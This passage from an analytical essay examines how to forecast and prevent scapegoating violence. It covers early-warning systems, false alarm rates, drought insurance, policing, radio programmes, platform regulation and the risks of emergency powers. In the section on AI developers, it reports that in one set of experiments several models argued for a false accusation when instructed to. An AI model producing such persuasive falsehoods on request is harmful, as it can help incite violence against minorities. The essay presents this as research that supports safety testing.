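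The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of the countries that went on to have a new mass killing had ranked in the top 30. Thirty countries chosen at random would include about 18 percent of them, so the ranking is much better than chance. But only about two countries a year have a new mass killing, so in a typical year about 28 of the top 30 do not.

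The ranking is also too slow to catch a sudden crisis. The assessment for 2024 and 2025 used data from 2023 and came out in December 2024, when almost half of the forecast period had passed. It did not account for the 2024 violence against protesters in Bangladesh or the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria.

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University use another system, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), to predict deaths in armed conflict up to 36 months ahead (PRIO, *VIEWS*). VIEWS updates its forecasts every month, using data that include past violence, economic conditions, climate and political institutions. PRIO (2025) reports that the forecasts correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024.

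This record is less impressive than it sounds, because many wars last for years and repeating the previous year's list would probably have done quite well. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most models in an earlier forecasting contest did worse than a forecast of no change. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025) also found that forecasts based only on recent violence matched or beat more complicated ones.

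In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) tested their forecasting models on the years 2018 to 2023 and beat benchmarks based on past conflict. But PRIO reported in February 2025 that one of its own benchmarks was leading the live contest that followed, with their models among the closest behind it for local forecasts.

Past violence is a good guide to where a war will continue, but it is little help in identifying a peaceful town where people are about to attack their neighbours. Hegre (2023), who leads VIEWS, wrote in a presentation that "forecasting onset of conflict is very hard". Mittermaier and colleagues add that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will start. This makes them less useful for timing protection to dangerous periods.

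These systems also forecast kinds of violence other than pogroms. The main VIEWS forecasts cover conflicts in which a government is one of the sides. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world, publishes weekly forecasts for each province over the next six four-week periods. ACLED's *CAST methodology* says these forecasts cover battles, explosions and violence against civilians. It does not list rioting, which is how ACLED normally classifies mob violence.

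Hardship alone is easier to forecast. FEWS NET uses food prices, household income, rainfall and crop production to project hunger on a five-point scale, usually about eight months ahead. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) found that 78 percent of FEWS NET's projections matched later assessments, although accuracy varied a lot between regions. An earlier study of 25 countries, which the evaluation cites, found 84 percent accuracy overall, but accuracy fell sharply during severe food crises.

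The famine warning network FEWS NET stopped operating for part of 2025, amid disruption to American aid funding, and said it would try to fill the resulting gaps in its data (FEWS NET, 2025). Even a perfect famine forecast would not be enough to predict persecution, because most hungry communities never attack anyone.

### Ninety-three false alarms in a hundred

In the Russian data, the average district (one of Grosfeld and colleagues' grid cells) had about a 0.5 percent chance of a pogrom each year. Adding their estimates for a local crop failure and for high grain prices, both during political turmoil, raises this to about 7 percent. Suppose an alarm goes off in 100 of the 576 districts, and the risk elsewhere stays at 0.5 percent:

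| | Pogrom | No pogrom |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (100 districts) | 7 | 93 |
| No alarm (476 districts) | about 2 | about 474 |

Only 7 of the 100 alarms are followed by a pogrom, but they cover about seven of the nine pogroms. A real system would probably do worse, partly because high grain prices affected the whole Pale, so districts without an alarm would also have been in more danger than usual. The 7 percent figure also comes from the same pogroms that researchers used to find the pattern, and patterns usually predict new events less well.

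In *Predicting Local Violence*, Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2014) trained models on violence in 242 Liberian communities in 2010, then forecast violence in 2012 before collecting that year's data. The models predicted up to 88 percent of the violence, which included communal and extrajudicial attacks as well as crime. But they also wrongly predicted violence in so many communities that only 33 to 50 percent of all their forecasts were correct.

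Whether it makes sense to act on an alarm depends on the cost of acting. If p is the probability of a pogrom, r is the share of that risk a measure removes and L is the harm a pogrom does, the measure is worth taking when its cost C is less than

p × r × L.

If the measure halves a 7 percent risk of a pogrom, it lowers the risk by 3.5 percentage points (p × r = 0.07 × 0.5). It is worthwhile if its burden is less than 3.5 percent of the harm a pogrom would do. The authorities would have to act on about 29 alarms, on average, to prevent one pogrom. In ordinary years, when the risk is 0.5 percent, they would have to take the measure 400 times to prevent one.

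Warning a police chief takes little effort, so it is clearly worth doing 29 times to prevent one pogrom. Stationing soldiers in 29 districts for a year is expensive and could leave other places unguarded. Moving a minority out of its homes 29 times would greatly harm the people the moves were meant to protect.

Afghanistan ranked highest in the Early Warning Project's 2023–24 assessment, with a mass killing risk of only 6.5 percent. In *How to Use The Early Warning Project's Statistical Risk Assessment*, Landau argues that mass killings are so destructive that trying to prevent them is still important. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) expect many false alarms in forecasts of genocide, but think the forecasts can be useful if the list of countries at risk is short enough to monitor.

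Officials may stop responding to alarms if most prove false. If each alarm carries a 7 percent risk of a pogrom, about 48 percent of officials who had received ten alarms would never have seen a pogrom follow one. Some alarms might also look false because the police responded and deterred a mob.

### Countries are easier than districts

Nearly all the pogroms in the Russian data happened in twelve years. During those years, the average district had about a 5 percent chance of a pogrom, compared with about 0.01 percent in the other 116 years. So someone who knew that a wave was under way would have known most of what there was to know about a district's risk, even without information on local conditions.

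On average, about 31 districts had a pogrom in each of those twelve years. A forecaster could have been almost certain of a pogrom somewhere in the Pale, but would usually have been wrong to predict one in a particular district. Whether a particular town had a pogrom could depend on a fight in a tavern or the behaviour of one police officer, but such accidents largely average out across hundreds of towns.

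Modern forecasts are also more accurate for whole countries than for small areas. In *ViEWS2020*, Hegre, Bell and colleagues (2020) tested forecasts of armed conflict in Africa from 2016 to 2018. The forecasts for whole countries scored 0.864 on a measure that rewards catching conflicts without raising false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Scores were "markedly lower" for squares about 55 kilometres across.

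Part of this difference arises because a larger area is more likely to see violence. According to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), 77 countries, or 40 percent, had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. In an average month, fewer than 0.4 percent of the squares in Africa and the Middle East have any. These figures cover different periods and regions, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap.

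National forecasts are less useful for deciding where to send help. In December 2025 the Early Warning Project estimated that India had a 7.5 percent chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. In a country of more than a billion people, this figure does little to identify which town or minority is in danger.

Local forecasts also go out of date faster than national ones. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) forecasts local violence only six months ahead because twelve months is probably too far to predict reliably from recent patterns of violence. A sensible compromise would be to use slow-changing national data to decide which countries should prepare, and recent events to decide when and where to act.

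### Would the old rates still apply?

The link between cold weather and attacks on Jews disappeared after about 1600, so a warning system based on medieval Europe would have raised false alarms for the next two centuries. The Russian rates could be just as misleading today, because most modern governments have more police than the tsar's did and many support people who lose their income.

It is also unclear whether to apply the absolute or the relative increase in risk from the Russian example to a modern country. In that example, the alarm raised the risk by 6.5 percentage points, a fourteenfold increase. Suppose a district in a modern country has a 0.01 percent chance of mob violence against a minority in an ordinary year. Violence would follow about one alarm in 700 if the alarm still multiplies the risk by 14, but about one in 15 if it still adds 6.5 points. We can't tell from the Russian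 data which estimate is closer to the truth, and the answer determines whether any but the cheapest measures are worth taking.

The target of scapegoating may also change. A system that monitored only minorities with a history of persecution would have missed the cholera rioters' attacks on doctors.

Publishing a warning could also do harm. If a government names a town as a place where migrants are likely to be attacked, businesses may leave, making the town poorer. Residents who hate migrants may also conclude that many of their neighbours agree with them, which is how Bradley and colleagues explain the rise in hate crime after the Brexit referendum. These are reasons to give the most detailed local warnings privately to people who can help.

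Keeping warnings secret also has risks, because people in danger need to know about it. If only the government has the warning, it can ignore it or use it as an excuse to silence its critics, and in some countries the government is itself the likely attacker. A public list of countries at risk would probably be of little use to propagandists, since food prices and election dates are already public. A live map showing which accusations were catching on in which towns would help them much more.

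Even good warnings often fail to prevent atrocities. Since the Early Warning Project began publishing its assessments in 2014, mass atrocities have taken place in Burma, South Sudan and Ethiopia. The project says there were warnings in cases like these, but they "have simply not prompted enough early action".

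## Which protections work, and should they be timed to bad periods?

Some protections can wait until there is warning of a bad period, but others must already be in place when the warning comes. A government that learns in May that the harvest will probably fail in September has time to send food, move police and explain on the radio why grain will be scarce, but not to set up a pension system or reform a police force that sides with the mob.

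Hardly anyone has tested whether these measures reduce scapegoating. Most studies count insurgent attacks, fights over pasture or protests, so they can show whether a measure makes hard times less violent, but not whether it stops people from blaming a minority.

### Making bad years less bad

Miguel suggests paying regular pensions to elderly women in Meatu, the Tanzanian district where witch murders doubled in years of drought or flood. Each pension would bring money into the household only while the woman lived, so her relatives would have a reason to keep her alive. Witch killings in South Africa's Northern Province fell dramatically after the government introduced an old-age pension in the early 1990s. But apartheid ended in the same years, and Miguel accepts that too much else changed for anyone to be sure the pension was responsible.

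Miguel's estimates also imply that raising incomes in Meatu from $197 per person to the national average of $256 would prevent about 0.1 witch murders per village each year. The average village had only about 0.09, so an extra $59 per person would supposedly end witch killing altogether, which is hard to believe. The calculation assumes that extreme rainfall leads to murder only by making people poorer, yet Miguel found no clear sign that it increased murders less in richer villages. The effect of rainfall also shrinks by a third and is no longer statistically significant once he controls for whatever affected the whole district in a given year.

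A pension could still save lives where families want to be rid of someone. WTOP's *Beaten, banished, killed* (2025) reports that more than 70 percent of the cases handled by Advocacy for Alleged Witches, a group founded by the Nigerian campaigner Leo Igwe, involve older people. Igwe says families sometimes use an accusation as an excuse to abandon a relative they no longer want to care for. A pension would do less when the accusation follows a death, as it often does. D+C's *Accused of witchcraft, Malawi's elderly people are still being killed* describes how two elderly women died in a Malawian village in January 2021, when people accused them of witchcraft and stoned them. The sudden death of one woman's 28-year-old grandson had set off the violence.

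Miguel also proposed insurance against extreme rainfall, and Kenya has since tried something similar for herders. Satellites measure the drought in each district, and when it passes a set threshold, insured herders receive a payment without anyone having to count dead cattle. Without insurance, herders keep extra animals as savings, and in a drought they have to drive the animals onto land that farmers and other groups are using, where fights break out.

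In *Insuring Peace*, Gehring and Schaudt (2023) tracked conflict across Kenya from 2001 to 2020 as the scheme spread. Where insurance coverage in the surrounding area was one standard deviation higher, the increase in conflict risk from drought was about 23 percent smaller. The scheme expanded in steps rather than by lottery, so the places that got it early may have been different to begin with. But they found that drought had been no less likely to lead to conflict in those places beforehand, which makes the result fairly credible. Using low official values for a human life, they estimate that each dollar of subsidy saved lives worth 10 to 22 cents, so a government would also need other reasons to pay for it.

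*Weathering conflict*, which draws on 40 seasons of data from households in Kenya and Ethiopia, found that the insurance payouts reduced conflict during droughts, but being insured made conflict worse in rainy seasons when pasture was plentiful.

India's rural job guarantee served much the same purpose on a far larger scale. It promised every rural household 100 days of manual work a year at the minimum wage. The economist Thiemo Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary* reports that when monsoon rainfall was 10 percent lower, farm output fell by about 4.5 percent and participation in the scheme rose by about 4.6 percent. It also reports that the level of conflict in a district depended on the monsoon before the scheme but not afterwards. According to SabrangIndia, which interviewed Fetzer, the districts that depended most on the rain benefited most.

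In *Guns and Butter?*, Khanna and Zimmermann (2015) found the opposite for the scheme's first year. They compared districts just poor enough to be included with districts that narrowly missed out, since the government started with the poorest. They estimated that the scheme led to about 914 extra deaths in the year after it began. That looks too high, because SabrangIndia puts all casualties of the Maoist conflict at 5,235 between 2007 and 2013, or about 750 a year. A rise in deaths is easier to believe than its estimated size. The police started more of the attacks and the insurgents suffered most, probably because villagers who expected to benefit from the scheme gave the police more information.

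The two results are compatible if the violence rose at first and then fell. *(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?* (2014) found a large long-run reduction, overwhelmingly in districts where the state already worked reasonably well. A government that launches such a scheme during a crisis might therefore see violence rise before it falls. This may not apply to disputes between neighbours, where there is no obvious equivalent to people who inform on guerrillas.

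India's replacement for the scheme, which took effect in July 2026, raises the maximum to 125 days of work but drops the feature that made the scheme work as insurance. Nair (2026), in *Centre releases VB G RAM G framework*, reports that each state now gets a set allocation and has to pay for anything beyond it. In a drought, more people will ask for work, and the states will have to find the extra money just as their farmers are earning less.

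Cash transfers have a worse record. *Cash and Conflict* (Premand and Rohner, 2024) covers nearly 4,000 villages in Niger over seven years, where the government chose at random which villages would receive transfers. It found that the transfers did not reduce conflict and may have raised it by 0.63 percentage points in the short term, largely through terrorist attacks by foreign rebel groups. Armed groups may want to steal the money or stop the government from looking useful. *Can social assistance reduce violent conflict and civil unrest?* found that a public works programme in Ethiopia made no difference to violent events but cut the chance of civil unrest by almost half. Much of that unrest was protest against the government, so the people who stayed at home would not necessarily have attacked a minority.

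Income support therefore seems most promising where a failed harvest leads fairly directly to a fight over land, food or debt. The Russian pogroms may have been such a case, if Grosfeld and colleagues are right that lenders stopped giving peasants more time to repay during political turmoil. A public scheme could have kept paying peasants through the turmoil if the government running it had survived, but it would have done less to counter the rumour that Jews had killed the tsar.

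### Police, courts and leaders

Public accusations of witchcraft have been illegal in Tanzania since 1928, but the law has done little to protect the accused. In the late 1970s, according to Miguel, the regional government arrested 897 people on suspicion of witch killings. Twelve died in police custody. The government quickly called off the campaign and later released the other detainees. Many residents thought the officials were siding with witches.

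The campaign failed partly because it was brutal, but Miguel expects residents to resist any tougher policing, since most of them believe killing witches is good for the community. Relatives are often involved in the killings, which probably explains why witnesses are also scarce. It also makes the victims harder for police to protect than people threatened by a mob.

Sending more police after a warning helps only if they would defend the minority. In the Russian pogroms of 1905, local police often joined the attackers. A government has to ensure this willingness years in advance, through recruitment, training and the prosecution of police who join attacks.

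Britain could rely on its police in August 2024. After the first riots, a list of new targets, including immigration lawyers' offices, circulated online. On 7 August the police had about 6,000 riot-trained officers ready, and courts had already begun sending rioters to prison. Few rioters came, and large crowds of anti-racist protesters filled the streets instead. The officers, the sentences and the counter-protesters could each have kept rioters away, and some of the planned gatherings may never have been serious. Still, the response shows that a government whose police and courts already work can ready thousands of officers and start imprisoning rioters within about a week.

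Leaders can act even faster by saying that an accusation is false, but it is hard to know how much this helps. Most of the plague-year persecutions that Jedwab and colleagues counted came after Pope Clement VI had defended the Jews. However, the plague was still spreading when he spoke, and nobody can count the towns that listened to him. In 1987, Tanzania's President Mwinyi went to Meatu and asked a rally about the women they were killing, "how come they suddenly become witches?" The murders continued, though there might have been more without him.

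A denial probably works better when it comes with the true story. After the Southport murders, the law kept the police from giving that story in full. In May 2025, when a man drove a car into crowds celebrating Liverpool's football title, the police announced within hours that they had arrested a white British man, and no riot followed. That August, new national guidance encouraged police forces to consider disclosing the ethnicity and nationality of people charged in high-profile cases.

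If the police announce a suspect's ethnicity only when he is white, people will assume he isn't white when the police say nothing. If they always announce it, they will sometimes confirm that the suspect belongs to the group under suspicion. The facts then don't protect that group from scapegoating, because people can still blame thousands of its members for what one of them did. So the police need a consistent rule before a crisis, and leaders need a response to collective blame that applies whoever the suspect is.

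### Changing beliefs, or changing what people think is normal

Ten years after the genocide, a Rwandan radio station began broadcasting *New Dawn*, a soap opera about two villages that fall out over land and government favours until one attacks the other. A couple from opposite sides start a youth movement for peace. The writers wanted to teach listeners how prejudice turns into violence, and to show ordinary people speaking out against leaders who encourage it.

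Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested it on 480 adults in 12 communities. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one in each pair to hear *New Dawn*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Every month for a year, researchers played four episodes to each group, then let people talk as they normally would.

The lessons about violence had almost no effect on what listeners believed. Both groups gave similar answers about how mass violence develops and whether bystanders share responsibility for it. In group discussions, people who had heard *New Dawn* were more likely than the other group to say that "evil people" cause violence (17.4 percent compared with 4.9 percent), an idea the programme had tried to disprove.

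Listeners' sense of how people should behave did change. If a person had a 50 percent chance of telling their children to marry within their own group, a year of *New Dawn* would have lowered it to about 40 percent. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree with something. When researchers asked people in front of their neighbours whether there was mistrust, 39 percent of comments in the health groups flatly denied it, although people had admitted it in private. In the *New Dawn* groups, only 7 percent did. Paluck also reports that listeners cooperated more and were more open about disagreements in practice.

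This is encouraging. If people attack a minority partly because they think their neighbours approve, a programme could protect the minority without changing anyone's private opinion. But Paluck's distinction between beliefs and norms is less clear than she suggests. She counts disagreement with "It is naive to trust" as a change in norms, though it looks like an ordinary belief. The study also covered only twelve communities, and telling a researcher that people should speak up is much easier than standing up to an armed crowd. The groups heard the programme over a year, so a government could hardly start one after a warning and expect results that month.

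A warning about a particular rumour can be much quicker. Officials often know which accusations to expect, because the same ones return. If food is about to become expensive, they can explain why before anyone blames the traders. Psychologists call answering a false claim before people encounter it prebunking. People may forget a warning that comes too early, since the effects of AI conversations about politics faded by more than half within a month. Once people have heard the rumour, the warning is an ordinary correction. A badly worded warning will also introduce the rumour to people who would never have heard it otherwise.

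Correcting a rumour that has already spread is difficult but possible. In Rabb and colleagues' experiment, an AI that gave people evidence reduced their belief in a conspiracy theory far more than calling the theory dangerous did. So an official who only condemns a rumour leaves out the evidence, which is the more effective part. Chatbots could give evidence to a great many people at once, but in the first few hours of a crisis they may have none to give, because nobody may know what happened.

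### What platforms have to do

Germany's NetzDG law required large social media companies to remove illegal hateful posts, within 24 hours in clear cases. Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that it made far-right users' tweets about refugees 4 percent less toxic. They also compared towns with more and fewer far-right social media users, before and after the law, and found that anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1 percent for each standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. At the rate of about 1,670 attacks a year in Müller and Schwarz's earlier study, 1 percent is around 17 attacks a year.

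The law seems to have worked partly by making it harder for attackers to coordinate, and it did not change attitudes to refugees. This suggests that in an emergency, platforms should first look for posts that name a place and a time. Removing every hostile opinion would be much more work and might achieve less.

Germany repealed most of NetzDG in 2024, when the EU's Digital Services Act took over. The EU law has no general 24-hour deadline. It requires the largest platforms to assess every year whether their services create serious risks, for example to public security, and to reduce those risks. In a crisis, defined as a serious threat to public security or public health in a large part of the EU, the European Commission can also require these platforms to examine how they are contributing to the threat and to take proportionate action. National regulators have to recommend this first, and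 the measures last for up to three months and can be extended once, for up to three more.

That procedure suits a war or a pandemic better than a rumour. The British riots of 2024 lasted about a week, and might well have ended before the regulators had met. The threshold also excludes a panic in a single town, however dangerous it is to residents.

Britain's Online Safety Act relies mainly on permanent duties to deal with illegal content. In special circumstances, a minister can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to require platforms to publish a statement about how they are responding to a threat. This may embarrass a company into acting, but the company does not have to change how it recommends posts. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the act, even if fully in force, would have made little or no difference to the misleading posts of summer 2024, because most of them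 were legal.

In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that platforms should prepare a plan for handling surges of illegal content in a crisis, and that large platforms should keep a direct line open to the police. This sensibly separates permanent measures from timed ones. The company does the slow work beforehand, by hiring people who read the local language and agreeing who decides what, so that in a crisis it can stop promoting an unverified accusation within minutes. After the Southport murders, X and TikTok instead promoted unverified accusations.

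### What AI developers have to do

OpenAI and Anthropic ban customers year-round from using their models for covert influence operations, and both close accounts they catch doing it. These rules do little to stop someone who runs a freely available model on his own computer, because the developer cannot see what he is doing. Even small models of this kind can be persuasive, so a determined propagandist might lose little by switching to one.

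Developers also disagree about whether to test for persuasion before they release a model. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities tracked under its safety framework, and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework to cover models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and do severe harm at scale.

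The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, takes the same position as Google. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

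These tests could easily miss the danger of scapegoating because they look for harm on a very large scale, and a pogrom can start with a single accusation in one town. A model that is no more persuasive than its competitors might pass comfortably and still help someone write a convincing story about poisoned wells. Costello and colleagues' experiments suggest it would be more useful to test whether a model will argue for a false accusation when told to. GPT-5.2 usually would not, while three rival models did. Developers have to train a model not to do this, so they cannot wait for a crisis to begin.

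Other measures could start within hours. A developer could search more closely for accounts producing accusations about a recent event, or have its chatbot say that nobody has yet identified the culprit. Developers already do something like this for elections. In 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about candidates and voting, and OpenAI and Anthropic referred American voters to outside sources of voting information. But election dates are known in advance, and the two companies' frameworks and the EU code, as published in 2025, do not commit anyone to similar steps when a bank collapses or a rumour starts about a minority.

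Refusing to answer would probably be the wrong measure to copy. Someone who asks a chatbot whether migrants set a fire and gets no answer will ask somebody else. A cautious answer with a source at least tells them what the police have said.

### The case against waiting for bad times

On 27 February 1933, a fire gutted the chamber of the German parliament. The police arrested a Dutchman at the scene, and most historians think he acted alone. Hitler's government blamed a communist plot, and the next day it obtained an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly. The decree stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945.

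This is a serious problem for any plan to give governments extra powers in dangerous periods, since the government may be the one spreading the scapegoating story. Democracies can misuse such powers too. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and within weeks the authorities used it to put two dozen climate activists under house arrest. The state of emergency lasted almost two years, and parliament then wrote several of its powers into ordinary law.

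The usual safeguard is to give every emergency power an expiry date, as the Digital Services Act does. This helps, but expiry dates can be extended, and France's parliament extended its state of emergency six times. A better safeguard is to choose carefully which measures to tie to bad periods. Insurance payouts, guards outside mosques and prompt statements of the facts give officials hardly any new power over anyone, so it matters much less if they continue for too long.

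Restrictions on speech are also most likely to do damage in hard times, when people have the most to complain about. People who protested against plague measures in Bombay in the 1890s, for example, had good reason to be angry with officials. A rule against blaming anyone for a food shortage would protect grain traders from a mob, but also a minister who had sold off the reserves. A narrow ban on inciting violence against an ethnic or religious group avoids most of this problem. It can also be permanent, because such incitement is harmful at any time.

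Some people will take an official denial as proof of a cover-up, especially during political turmoil, when many have stopped trusting the government. Tanzanian officials met this suspicion when they defended women feared by their neighbours. But silence leaves the rumour unanswered, as it did in Southport. Governments can reduce the risk by publishing evidence that others can check, and by asking people whom the doubters already trust to speak first. They have to build relationships with those people in calmer years.

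Delay is the strongest practical argument for permanent measures. Suppose a measure removes a share r of the violence once it is running, but takes t days to start, and the violence is spread evenly over T days. The share it prevents is then

r × (1 − t/T).

A measure that would halve a month of violence prevents only a third of it if it takes ten days to start. If the violence lasts a week, it prevents nothing. On the other hand, if one year in ten is dangerous, a measure that runs only in dangerous years costs roughly a tenth as much as a permanent one, so a government may reasonably accept some delay for expensive measures such as extra police. Most protections can combine the two:

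| Protection | What has to exist beforehand | What can start after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Income support | A list of recipients and a way to pay them | Larger or earlier payments |
| Policing | Officers and courts willing to protect the minority | More officers near likely targets |
| Official statements | Clear rules on what the police may disclose | The known facts, with evidence |
| Broadcasting | Months of programmes about speaking out | Answers to a particular rumour |
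| Platforms | Moderators who know the language, and a crisis plan | A halt to recommending unverified accusations |
| AI developers | Models trained not to argue for false accusations | Closer monitoring, and sourced answers about the event |

Nobody has compared a timed version of any of these measures with a permanent one. The choice therefore depends partly on what a measure does when the alarm is false, as it would have been in 93 of the 100 districts in the Russian example. An early food payment leaves such a district slightly better off, and a few extra patrols mostly waste the officers' time. A ban on public meetings would give people there a new grievance, which they might blame on the minority the ban was meant to protect.
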